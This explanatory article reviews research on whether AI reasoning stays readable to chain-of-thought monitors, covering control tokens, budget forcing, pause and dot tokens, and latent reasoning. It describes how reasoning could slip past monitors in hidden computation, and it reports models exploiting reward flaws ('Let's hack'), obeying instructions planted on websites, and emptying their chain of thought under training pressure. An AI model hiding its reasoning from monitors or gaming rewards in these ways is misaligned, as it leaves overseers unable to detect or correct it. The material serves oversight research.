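# Control tokens, filler tokens and latent reasoning: effects on the monitorability of chain of thought

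## Why models write out their reasoning and why overseers read it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Given a hard problem, most current models write out their working before they answer. They may restate the problem, try an approach, check a sum and start again. Researchers call this intermediate text the chain of thought (CoT). Developers train models to produce it because it raises accuracy, and overseers can also read it. A developer can use a second program, called a monitor, to check the chain of thought for signs that the first model is cheating on a test or sabotaging its task. The monitor is now commonly a language model too, and it reviews the first model's actions, its chain of thought or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

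Reading a model's reasoning helps overseers only if the reasoning stays in the text. Developers can add control tokens, which start, stop, lengthen or label reasoning without stating any of its steps. They can have a model write filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer, and let it compute while it writes them. They can also have the model carry its intermediate results in internal vectors or invented symbols instead of readable text, which is called latent reasoning. Whether any of these techniques hides substantial reasoning from a monitor depends on how much a model can compute between one written word and the next.

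### From tokens to a forward pass

A model's input and output are sequences of tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary also contains special tokens that don't correspond to ordinary text. One marks the start of the user's turn, and another may mark where reasoning ends and the answer begins.

Nearly all leading models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer as a series of additions to a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model first turns each token into a vector, which a stack of layers then updates. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. Both parts take their input from these vectors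 and add their results back. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. It does no processing itself but carries information between layers, so layer 40 can still use what layer 10 added unless a layer in between has erased it.

After the last layer, the model turns the final position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary and uses the scores to pick the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The model then appends the new token to the sequence and runs again.

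Attention needs access to the earlier positions. For each of them, every layer computes a key, which determines how strongly later positions draw on it, and a value, which is the information they receive. Software stores these keys and values in the KV cache so that the model need not recompute them for each new token. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model could rebuild everything in the cache from the tokens alone. But a person who reads the tokens does not see what the cache contains. For example, the cached vectors for a filler token such as a dot can hold an intermediate result that later positions use.

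### Why layers run out

Starting with 3 and repeatedly squaring, keeping only the last three digits each time, gives 9, 81, 561, 721, 841 and 281. Calculating each number requires the one before it.

Now imagine a toy transformer with three layers, in which one layer can do one squaring. In a single forward pass it gets from 3 to 561 and has no layers left. If it must answer at once, it can only guess. If it may write, it emits "561". That token enters the next forward pass at the bottom, as input to the first layer, and the three layers take it through 721 and 841 to 281. Two passes have done six steps, and a longer chain would just need more writing. (Real layers do not divide the labour so neatly, and with three-digit numbers a model could memorise the whole table. The example stands in for longer chains.)

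The serial depth of a computation is the number of steps that must happen one after another. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that, without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems that very shallow circuits of logic gates can solve. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. In experiments, written steps greatly raised accuracy on iterated squaring and on composing permutations (tracking a long series of shuffles), and the gains were largest in models with few layers.

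The limit also appears in school arithmetic. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) recounts a 2021 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of word problems. Its accuracy was 20.6% with written steps and 5.2% without them. That model was small by today's standards, but later evidence also suggests that models depend on written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete without written reasoning. That length has doubled about half as fast as the length of software tasks that models can complete with written reasoning, which doubles every 182 days by a well-known estimate. The comparison is rough because the two trends come from different kinds of task. Redwood Research attributes most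 capability gains since GPT-4 to reasoning outside the single forward pass.

Spare token positions give a model parallel width, or room for simultaneous work, whereas spare layers let it do more steps in sequence. Parallel width helps with a task like adding eight numbers. Adding them one at a time takes seven additions in a row, but if four positions each add a pair at the same time, two more add those results, and one finishes, it takes three rounds. Parallel width doesn't help with the squarings, because each one needs the previous result. A hundred spare positions could all square 3 at once, but none could square 561 until the earlier squarings had produced it.

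*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves a version of this for pause tokens, which are filler tokens that developers add to the vocabulary and train for the purpose. Pause tokens widen the computation and let the model solve more problems, but not problems that need more serial steps than its layers allow. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that padding the input with extra tokens controls width, while looping, or running the same layers several times, controls depth. These theorems concern what some setting of the weights could compute as inputs grow, and training may never find that setting. A model with a hundred layers can also perform many serial steps before it writes anything.

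### The case for reading the chain of thought

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) based an argument for oversight on this limit. People from most of the leading laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wrote or endorsed the paper.

A model's computation can be drawn as a grid, with token positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Information moves up through the layers and, through attention, right to later positions, but it returns to the first layer only when the model writes a token. Any sequence of steps that is long enough relative to the number of layers must therefore pass through the chain of thought. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) have since formalised this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* as the length of the longest run of serial steps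 that does not pass through human-readable text.

This architectural fact matters for safety only if two more premises hold. The first is that people can understand the text. Korbak and colleagues expect this by default, because training on human writing gives models a strong tendency to use words roughly as people do. The second is that dangerous behaviour requires extended reasoning. They think this is likely for many of the most severe risks, such as a model copying its own weights out of a company's servers unnoticed, but they leave open whether it is true of serious harms in general.

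Even if both premises hold, the written reasoning may omit what a monitor is looking for. Korbak and colleagues grant that a model might write only the harmless-looking steps of a hard task while the incriminating ones stay in its internal activations. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports benign cases with this structure. In its running example, a model making a diagnosis may need written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but take the patient's age into account in one forward pass without mentioning it. A monitor checking whether age affected the diagnosis might then find no sign of it in the text, even though the model needed the written steps to reach its answer.

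Bürger and colleagues tested this using only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the answer without a chain of thought. They compared how often it reached that answer with and without a given patient attribute in the prompt. On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and a clinical attribute at least 24%, but the chains of thought almost never mentioned either influence. The four models came from the open Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, so the percentages may not carry over to the strongest systems, but the gap in the necessity argument does. Bürger and colleagues suspect that monitoring becomes reliable again when the monitored property takes many consecutive forward passes to work out. If they are right, the necessity argument is a good reason to expect monitoring to catch scheming that requires long reasoning,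 but little reason to expect it to catch a quick bias.

Korbak and colleagues give a second, weaker reason to read the reasoning, which is that models often think aloud even when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward, or explained that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) suggests that models do this because reinforcement learning rewards the final answer without penalizing the content of the reasoning, so they have no incentive to tidy it up. A training penalty on length could remove this habit, as could a model's awareness that someone is reading. Nobody has worked out how much of the success of monitoring so far depends on models needing to write out their reasoning and how much depends on habit.

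Written reasoning can also become less necessary as models become able to do more tasks without it (their no-CoT capability). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers already say GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, reasons less in visible text.

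### Monitorable and faithful

A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is monitorable to the extent that a monitor can use it to predict some property of the model's behaviour. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, Guan, Wang and colleagues stress that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model. For example, a monitor that doesn't understand French would learn nothing from a faithful chain of thought written in French. They also hold that full faithfulness is usually unnecessary for overseers, who want to know whether the model is about to do harm.

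Levy and colleagues explain why a model's written reasoning might not fully show how it reached its answer. They compare the model to a person solving a problem at a whiteboard while their memory resets every ten seconds, with time to add one word before each reset. That person would write whatever they needed to carry on, but would leave out most of the mental arithmetic and might well use private abbreviations.

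Levy and colleagues illustrate the point with the Catalan numbers, a sequence which begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and in which each entry is calculated from all the earlier ones. A program that writes down each entry and reads the list back can continue indefinitely, but the list does not show how it got from 14 to 42. The program could also add ten to each number it writes and subtract ten when it reads the number back. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and the calculation would still work. They conclude that reasoning tokens are the state of a computation and that researchers should decode them as such.

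The offset list proves that a private code is possible, but it is no evidence that models trained on human text use one. A monitor also may not need to know the algorithm, since someone who sees a plain 14 on the board can tell how far the calculation has got.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that evidence of faithfulness cannot stand in for evidence of monitorability, or vice versa, and gives an example of each case. In the first, an open model from DeepSeek analysed code for security flaws. Removing a direction in its activations tied to the step of identifying a flaw changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence that the written step corresponds to something inside the model that affects its verdict. Yet a jury of three OpenAI models,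 which saw the code, the reasoning and the reference answer, gave the analyses exactly the right grade only 42% of the time, while grading every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time.

In the second case, prompts claimed that an expert endorsed a wrong answer. For all 22 test cases, a monitor correctly identified whether the model had switched its answer. But seven attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the model failed.

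Neither case shows a clean separation. In the first, the evidence of faithfulness is only partial, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and in the second, a rule that used only the final answer did as well as the monitor. The experiments are thin, but the conceptual point still holds that a trace's readability, truthfulness and usefulness have to be established separately.

### Putting a number on it

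Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate (the share of bad cases it flags) by its true negative rate (the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag).

Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 coding tasks. A monitor flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 honest ones. Its true positive rate is 0.80, its true negative rate is 855/900, or 0.95, and its score is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags nothing would be right 90% of the time but score zero, as would one that flags everything. One that flags tasks by coin toss would score about 0.25. Each rate is calculated from only the cheating tasks or only the honest ones, so the score does not change merely because one model cheats more often than another, and researchers can use it to compare models.

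Some properties have no clean labels. For example, when a prompt hints that the answer is D and the model answers D, it is hard to tell whether the hint caused the answer. Guan and colleagues therefore run the question with and without the hint. In their example, the model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. At least 60 of those 85 points, about 71%, must come from the hint, so a monitor gets a full true positive rate if it flags 71% of the hinted answers. This score can be too high, because the hint actually causes 16 in 17 of those answers in the example, about 94%.

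They also compared monitors that see only the chain of thought with monitors that see only actions and final answers. The second kind, which is all overseers would have if readable reasoning disappeared, did substantially worse in almost every setting. In another experiment, they rewarded a model for making its chain of thought uninformative. The text shrank, in places to single filler words such as "Weasel", and the monitorability score fell. They thought the model was probably not using a hidden code but could not fully rule it out.

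A lone "Weasel" where the reasoning used to be could be an empty habit, or it could be cover for real work. The same three questions settle the matter for dots, learned symbols and internal vectors:

1. Does the model do useful computation there? If accuracy holds up when researchers remove or replace the tokens, probably not.
2. Does that computation add serial depth? It does if a result from the upper layers can return to the lower ones without passing through readable text. Otherwise the model has gained only width.
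3. Can anyone recover the content? The reader might be a monitor with nothing but the text, or a researcher with access to the model's internals and a tool such as the logit lens, which turns an internal state into the tokens it most resembles.

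## Control tokens that steer or label readable reasoning

Reasoning models usually write their chain of thought between an opening and a closing special token, then write the answer. These two tokens are the simplest control tokens. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that models give the tokens of their answers 3% to 20% higher probability than the tokens of their reasoning, as one would expect if the reasoning is a search and the answer only states its result.

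The tags matter much less than the text between them. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, tried a prompt meant to make models skip the reasoning segment. Qwen3-32B, an open model trained to work with or without reasoning, mostly complied. On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition for school students, its output shrank from about 15,000 tokens to 2,200 and its accuracy fell from 67% to 20%. QwQ-32B, which had no training in answering directly, still wrote about 8,200 tokens and scored 40%. Some of QwQ-32B's output was reasoning the prompt had failed to suppress, so a monitor should read everything a model writes rather than rely on the tags to locate the reasoning.

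### Budget forcing

The closing tag is an ordinary output token, so software can intercept it. In budget forcing, a technique from early 2025, the software replaces the closing tag with "Wait" when the model emits it. The model then continues reasoning, often by rechecking its work. To cut reasoning short, the software inserts the closing tag itself.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, applied budget forcing repeatedly to three small open models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. In one setting, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at nearly 16,000 tokens. Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, in *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, also found that budget forcing helps only in some cases.

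Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the early gain from adding "Wait" is an illusion. They treat a model's answers as points on a line, scattered around one centre, while the reward peaks at another. If the two centres are far apart, more scatter first raises the average reward, because more answers land near the peak, and then lowers it, because the answers spread too widely. In their formula, the average reward is highest when the variance of the answers plus the variance of the reward curve equals the squared distance between the centres. They found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers did become more scattered as they added "Wait".

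This explains the fall better than the rise. If the two centres coincide, extra scatter only lowers the reward, and at 82% accuracy the model's typical answer is already right on most questions. To gain a net five points, the model probably had to actually correct some errors. Either way, the extra reasoning is ordinary text that a monitor can read.

### Taking "Wait" away

If reasoning depended on the word "Wait" itself, banning it should lower accuracy. Wang, Feng and colleagues set the scores of "wait", "hmm", "but", "check", "verify" and similar words so low that the model could hardly ever choose them. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B's reasoning became 31% shorter and its accuracy rose from 66.7% to 68.0%. Qwen3-32B's reasoning became 14% shorter and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 64.4%. In an example they examined closely, the model still checked its work, but less often and using different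 words.

The ban lowered some models' scores. Kimi-VL, which reasons about images, dropped from 34.8% to 27.5% on one test. Smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating larger ones, lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025. Wang, Feng and colleagues attribute this to the imitation training, but these models had 4 to 14 billion parameters, compared with Qwen3-32B's 32 billion, so size may be part of the reason.

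*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) comes closer to showing that the words themselves matter. It finds that "So", "Hmm" and "Wait" tend to appear where the model's internal state is most informative about the correct answer, and that suppressing such tokens hurts accuracy more than suppressing others. But suppressing "Wait" also removes the sentences that would have followed it, so the drop in accuracy could come from losing those sentences rather than from anything the model computes at the word.

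*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models can reason well without the word "wait". The researchers looked at 18 runs in which developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The base models hardly used "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 points, and the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. Models mostly pick it up from training data that contains written-out reasoning. Kou and colleagues also taught a small model to begin sentences with "Wait" and then trained it with reinforcement learning. After 400 steps, its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word did not occur once in three million tokens.

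"Wait" can still help a monitor tell when a model has noticed an error. Kou and colleagues gave models partial solutions, some correct and some with one planted arithmetic mistake, and checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, Olmo-3-7B, an open model, wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the flawed solutions and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%. At these later rates, if one step in ten contained an error, only about a quarter of the "waits" would follow a real one. Because the rates changed with training, a monitor that treats the word as a sign of doubt needs recalibrating for each version of a model.

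The word also has more than one use. *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates cases by whether they come before or after a jump in the model's probability for its answer. The model is usually still exploring before the jump and usually double-checking its answer afterward.

Some computation takes place before the word "wait" appears. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) found a small set of features in a model's activations just before "wait" that make the word more or less likely. Altering these features changed the reasoning that followed, for example by making the model start again, recall a fact or double-check. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) decoded each layer and found that words that signal a turn, such as "but" and "however", become likely first, and "Wait" overtakes them only in later layers. So computation within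 a forward pass determines the change of direction, and the word then makes that change visible.

### A learned token in place of "Wait"

"Wait" is a convenient choice for budget forcing, but not necessarily the best one. In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) added a new token to the vocabulary and trained only its embedding, the vector that enters the first layer when the token appears. They started from the embedding of "Wait". During training, software replaced the model's first closing tag with the new token, and the model continued from there. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the vector according to whether the final answer was correct and properly formatted.

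They compared the result with ordinary "Wait" and with no forcing. The figures below are percentages of correct answers with up to three forced continuations. GSM8K is much easier than the other test. All three models learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Test | No forcing | "Wait" | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | GSM8K | 78.1 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Qwen 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 24.1 |
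| Qwen 7B | GSM8K | 88.8 | 91.7 | 94.9 |
| Qwen 7B | AIME 2024 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 46.8 |
| Llama 8B | GSM8K | 78.4 | 84.9 | 93.8 |
| Llama 8B | AIME 2024 | 35.7 | 38.4 | 41.3 |

The gains are clear on easy problems and mostly small on hard ones. They initially looked larger because the token also taught models to put the answer in the box that the scoring program required. With that program alone, the smallest model gained almost 15 points on GSM8K. The gain fell to under 6 points when a second language model judged the answers that the program couldn't parse.

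The token has no assigned meaning, but the text after it is plain English. In one example, a model wrongly calculated that a farm selling 252 eggs a day at $2 a dozen earns $7,938 a week. After software inserted the token, the model wrote "no, let me try that again" and reached the correct figure, $294. The learned token generally led to longer reasoning, which probably explains much of its advantage, although Ringel and colleagues found that it also did better among responses of similar length.

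### Tokens that count down a budget

*BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses control tokens to tell a model how much of its token limit is left. The prompt states the limit, and software inserts one of eight special tokens at each eighth of it. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the model gets a reminder every 500. The tokens mark fractions of the limit, so the same eight work for any limit.

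Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned models on solutions containing the reminders. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and ending close to the limit, and penalised overruns far more heavily than unused tokens. Across two mathematics tests and a range of limits, accuracy averaged 4.2% higher than the original models' and 5.7% higher than that of ThinkPrune, which trains models to reason briefly without reminders. On AIME 2024, the three scored about the same. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the small BudgetThinker model scored 16.3%, the original 14.8% and ThinkPrune 15.2%. With 10,000 tokens, all three scored between 27.8% and 28.9%.

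The original model wasn't trained to work to a limit, so that comparison mixes the effects of the reminders and the training. A version of BudgetThinker without the reminders is a better test, and it did worse on MATH-500, so they seem to help. Inserting a reminder every 50 tokens worked less well than every 250, which suggests the model uses the reminders to pace its reasoning and doesn't benefit from the extra token positions.

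The reward for length matters more to overseers than the control tokens do, because it trains the model to leave things out of its reasoning. Wen and colleagues did not check whether a monitor could have used the omitted material.

### Openings that switch a base model into reasoning

The control tokens above act on models that already reason at length. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, instead worked with base models and supplied only the first two tokens of each response. For Olmo-3-7B, these were a full stop with two line breaks, then "Okay", and they raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, also about the level of its trained counterpart.

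They found these openings without using any correct answers. They listed 20 openings that the model was already likely to write, used each one to sample 16 solutions to each of 30 problems, and kept the opening whose answers most often agreed with each other. They then used the same opening for every problem, so it could not contain any part of a solution. Extra length doesn't explain the gain, because some other openings produced about twice as much text and scored worse than no opening at all.

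Reinforcement learning seems to produce the same change by making the effective opening more likely. Training raised that opening's probability from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. Given the same preceding text, the base and trained models differed most in their predictions for the first two tokens and largely agreed after that.

"Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in part of Olmo's training data, so Wang, Dravid and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to associate the word with reasoning. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model on a reduced amount of it. Starting a response with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% without the replacement and 38.3% for "Okay". The model still used "chicken" to mean the bird in other contexts. In a similar experiment, they replaced "step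 by step" in the training data with "duck duck goose", and the instruction "Think duck duck goose" then worked about as well as "Think step by step".

None of the openings tested worked for Llama-3.1-8B. Inserting "Okay" in Olmo's response from the third paragraph on lowered accuracy. The comparison also covers only models that went straight from base training to reinforcement learning. Leading systems go through several training stages, which may add abilities that no opening could bring out.

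A monitor can't infer a control token's effect from the word's meaning, and small differences in form can also change the effect. On a set of unsafe requests, Olmo gave harmful responses 0.2% of the time when its response began with line breaks and "Okay", because it tended to reason about the request first. When it began with "Okay," on the same line, the rate was 42.4%. In both cases, the text that followed showed whether the model had reasoned about the request first.

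### Behavior Cue Reasoning

Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, designed control tokens with oversight in mind. Their models write three cues as they reason:

- [answer] comes before the model's current best answer. It appears at the start of the reasoning and again whenever that answer changes.
- [continue] signals that the model will go on reasoning.
- [stop] signals that it will finish.

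Software can also insert [continue] or [stop] to steer the model.

To make training data, Cui and colleagues cut off a model's existing reasoning after each step, added a line saying that time was up, and recorded the answer the model then gave. If the answers after five steps were 12, 12, 40, 40 and 36, the training text would contain [answer] three times, with 12, 40 and 36, where each first appeared. [continue] would follow 12 and 40, and [stop] would follow 36. Fine-tuning on such text taught models to write these cues themselves. Prompting and reinforcement learning had both failed because models fixated on whatever answer was already in the text. An ordinary model given one of these traces up to the point where the second answer was due repeated the first answer 73% of the time.

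They tested Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B on AIME 2025 and two text-based games. In Cookingworld the model gathers ingredients and prepares a meal, and in Hazardworld it collects objects on a grid while avoiding certain tiles, such as lava. Training with cues did not lower scores on any of the three tasks. For example, Qwen rose from 62.5% to 69.2% on AIME, and GLM rose from 36.6% to 46.7% in Cookingworld.

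The cues controlled the models more reliably in some domains than in others. On AIME, both models always stopped when software replaced [continue] with [stop]. When it replaced [stop] with [continue], they gave another answer only about a third of the time, and when Qwen did, it always repeated its previous answer. In Hazardworld, both cues worked at least 87% of the time. In Cookingworld, the models stopped after a forced [stop] only 55% to 64% of the time, and almost never when it was forced at the first [answer].

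**Saving tokens.** A second model, Qwen3-8B answering without reasoning, learned to decide at each [answer] whether the first model should continue. When it could read the full AIME reasoning, it learned to stop the first model just before that model would have stopped anyway, which did little to shorten attempts that were bound to fail. When Cui and colleagues showed it only the sequence of answers and the number of lines between them, it removed up to 50% of the wasted tokens, which is good evidence that the cues carry useful information about how the reasoning is going. They measured the savings on reasoning the first model had already written, and trained each monitor only once.

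**Preventing unsafe actions.** In Hazardworld, a language model was poor at detecting when a stretch of reasoning was leading to an unsafe action. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, never exceeded 66% with cues or 49% without. Cui and colleagues then built a rule-based monitor from the outcomes of actions in the training games, and it scored 99.54%. It checked each action the model proposed after [answer] and stored the latest safe one. If the model finally chose an unsafe action, the monitor substituted the safe one, or did nothing if there was none. More than 80% of the reasoning traces that ended in an unsafe action contained an earlier safe proposal. With the monitor, the success rate rose from 46% to 96%.

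The cues alone didn't make the model safer, since its success rate without the monitor was 46% with or without them. The monitor's rules also came from a small game in which it is easy to say which moves are unsafe. Blocking moves lowered the average reward, before deductions for breaking the rules too often, from 4.64 to 3.99. Blocking alone might also account for much of the improvement, but Cui and colleagues do not report the success rate when the same monitor blocks unsafe moves without looking for earlier proposals.

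### Whether a cue can misreport the model's state

The design doesn't guarantee that the answer after [answer] is the one the model would give if stopped there. The model's answer could change without a new cue, or it could write one answer when it would give another. Cui and colleagues say that their method avoids the problem of faithfulness by training the model to state its working answer directly. But that training makes accurate reports likely only on text like the training data, and they themselves describe the cues as learned tendencies rather than guarantees.

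The paper doesn't test whether a spontaneous [stop] or [answer] is accurate. Its experiments with swapped cues show only whether a model obeys [stop]. Researchers could easily test accuracy directly by cutting off the trained model at random points between cues, asking for its answer and comparing that with the last one it reported. Cui and colleagues used this procedure to build their training data but don't report using it to check the finished models.

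Writing an answer down may also change the model state that the answer is meant to report. Levy and colleagues stress that reasoning tokens feed into later computation and are not a log of earlier computation. When Qwen kept the same AIME answer after a forced [continue], the answer may have been fixed before it was written, or writing it may have kept the model from changing it. The fixation that Cui and colleagues saw in untrained models makes the second explanation plausible.

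The harm from a false report depends on how the monitor uses it. In Hazardworld the monitor also checks the final action, so a misleading [answer] could deprive it of a good substitute but could not make it allow an unsafe move. The monitor that saw only the list of answers had no such check. None of these models had an incentive to deceive a monitor, so the results provide little evidence about models that do.

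### Do these tokens carry any of the reasoning?

Most of the evidence suggests that tokens such as "Wait" and "Okay" contribute very little computation of their own. Larger models did about as well without "Wait", and "Chicken" could take over the role of "Okay". The main exception is that smaller models lost accuracy without "Wait", but this may be only because they also lost the checking that usually follows it.

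Control tokens also add little serial depth. When software inserts "Wait", a countdown token or a fixed opening, the token doesn't depend on anything the model has just computed, so it can't carry a result from the upper layers back to the lower ones. When the model itself chooses between [continue] and [stop], the choice carries back only one bit. Longer chains of steps have to run through the text between the control tokens.

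Like any token, a control token can hold information at its position in the KV cache. *Think Clearly* (2025) finds that the closing tag attends strongly to the reasoning tokens that contribute to the answer, so the model may well be gathering its results there. But this happens within a single forward pass, and the reasoning it draws on remains readable. A response also contains few control tokens, so they add little capacity for parallel computation. Pause tokens, which developers insert in larger numbers, are more likely to support hidden computation.

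Control tokens mostly direct reasoning that stays in the text. The continue-thinking token shows how that could change. Its vector was initialized as that of "Wait" and then trained to increase reward, with no requirement that a person be able to interpret it. Still, the token is the same on every problem, and plain English follows it. If a model could choose among many such tokens and write several in a row, as with abstract tokens, it could pass intermediate results from one forward pass to the next without putting them into words.

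## Pause tokens and dots trained into models

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that in 2023 tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well on common benchmarks with and without filler tokens. This raised the question of whether models could be trained to use the extra positions.

### Pause training

In *Think Before You Speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) added one new token to a model's vocabulary and trained the model with it in three steps.

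1. **Pretraining.** This is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The researchers inserted about 200 pause tokens at random places in each sequence of 2,048 tokens. They did not score any prediction for which the correct next token was a pause. If two pauses fell between "cat" and "sat", for example, training ignored the model's output at "cat" and at the first pause, and scored only its prediction of "sat" at the second. The model therefore learned to compute at pauses but not to write them.
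2. **Fine-tuning.** For each task, they added 10 or 50 pauses after the question and trained the model on the answer.
3. **Use.** Software adds the pauses after the question, ignores the model's output until the last one, and reads the answer from there.

They trained models with 130 million and about 1 billion parameters and tested them on nine tasks. The table gives the larger model's percentage scores on five of them, using whichever number of pauses worked better. The model answers questions about a passage in SQuAD, recalls facts in Natural Questions, and picks the most plausible next sentence in HellaSwag.

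| Task | No pauses | Fine-tuning only | Pretraining only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| Natural Questions | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| GSM8K | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| HellaSwag | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

Using pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning helped on eight of the nine tasks, but the gains were large only on SQuAD and CommonsenseQA. The one-point gain on GSM8K is about as large as the variation between runs. Using pauses in fine-tuning alone had little effect and sometimes made results worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that ordinary pretraining biases a model towards quick computation and that a short fine-tuning stage can't undo this bias.

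Most of the SQuAD gain seems to come from computation at the pauses themselves, rather than from pauses making pretraining more effective. In the pretraining-only column, where the model gets no pauses after pretraining, it keeps only 2 of the 19.5 points. Goyal and colleagues speculate that extra positions help with reading comprehension by letting the model attend to more parts of the passage at once.

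More pauses did not always help. On GSM8K, the score with 50 pauses was 7.7%, barely above the baseline. The smaller model improved on six tasks but not on SQuAD, perhaps because it lacked the capacity to do different things at different positions.

### Dots in place of a chain of thought

Benchmarks like these do not show what a model computes at its pauses. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues built a task, 3SUM, for which they could say what the extra positions should compute. The model receives a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit position, keeping only the last digit of each sum.

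Suppose the list is A = 05, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13. The first digits of B, C and D add up to 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and the second digits to 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. Both totals end in zero, so the answer is "True". A model can find this out by giving each pair of inputs its own dot:

| Dot | Pair | Sum | Third input needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 70 | 30 | No |
| 2 | A, C | 27 | 83 | No |
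| 3 | A, D | 18 | 92 | No |
| 4 | B, C | 97 | 13 | Yes, D |
| 5 | B, D | 88 | 22 | Yes, C |
| 6 | C, D | 35 | 75 | Yes, B |

In one layer, each dot attends to its two inputs and adds them. In the next, each dot searches the list for the input that would complete its triple. The position that produces the answer then checks whether any dot found a match. The dots work in parallel, and together the six dots cover all four possible triples. With 12 inputs there are 66 pairs and 220 triples, but the work still takes three steps.

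Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters. On lists of 12 three-digit inputs, it scored 100% with dots. Without dots, it scored 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data. On lists of six, it could learn the task with or without dots.

They also tested whether the model used the dots to compute its answers. They froze a model that had learned to solve lists of 14 with 184 dots, then retrained only its final attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them, or about 110. This roughly fits the pair method, since 14 inputs form 91 pairs. On an easier version that the model could solve without dots, 2% of the dots were enough for a perfect score.

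The model learned this from training data in which half the examples had dots and the other half had a written chain of thought listing the sum of each pair. When Pfau and colleagues trained it only on examples with dots, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, no better than answering immediately. The dots contain no intermediate answers to train on, so the only feedback is whether the final "True" or "False" was right. The written sums provide feedback at every step, and the skill then carries over to the dots.

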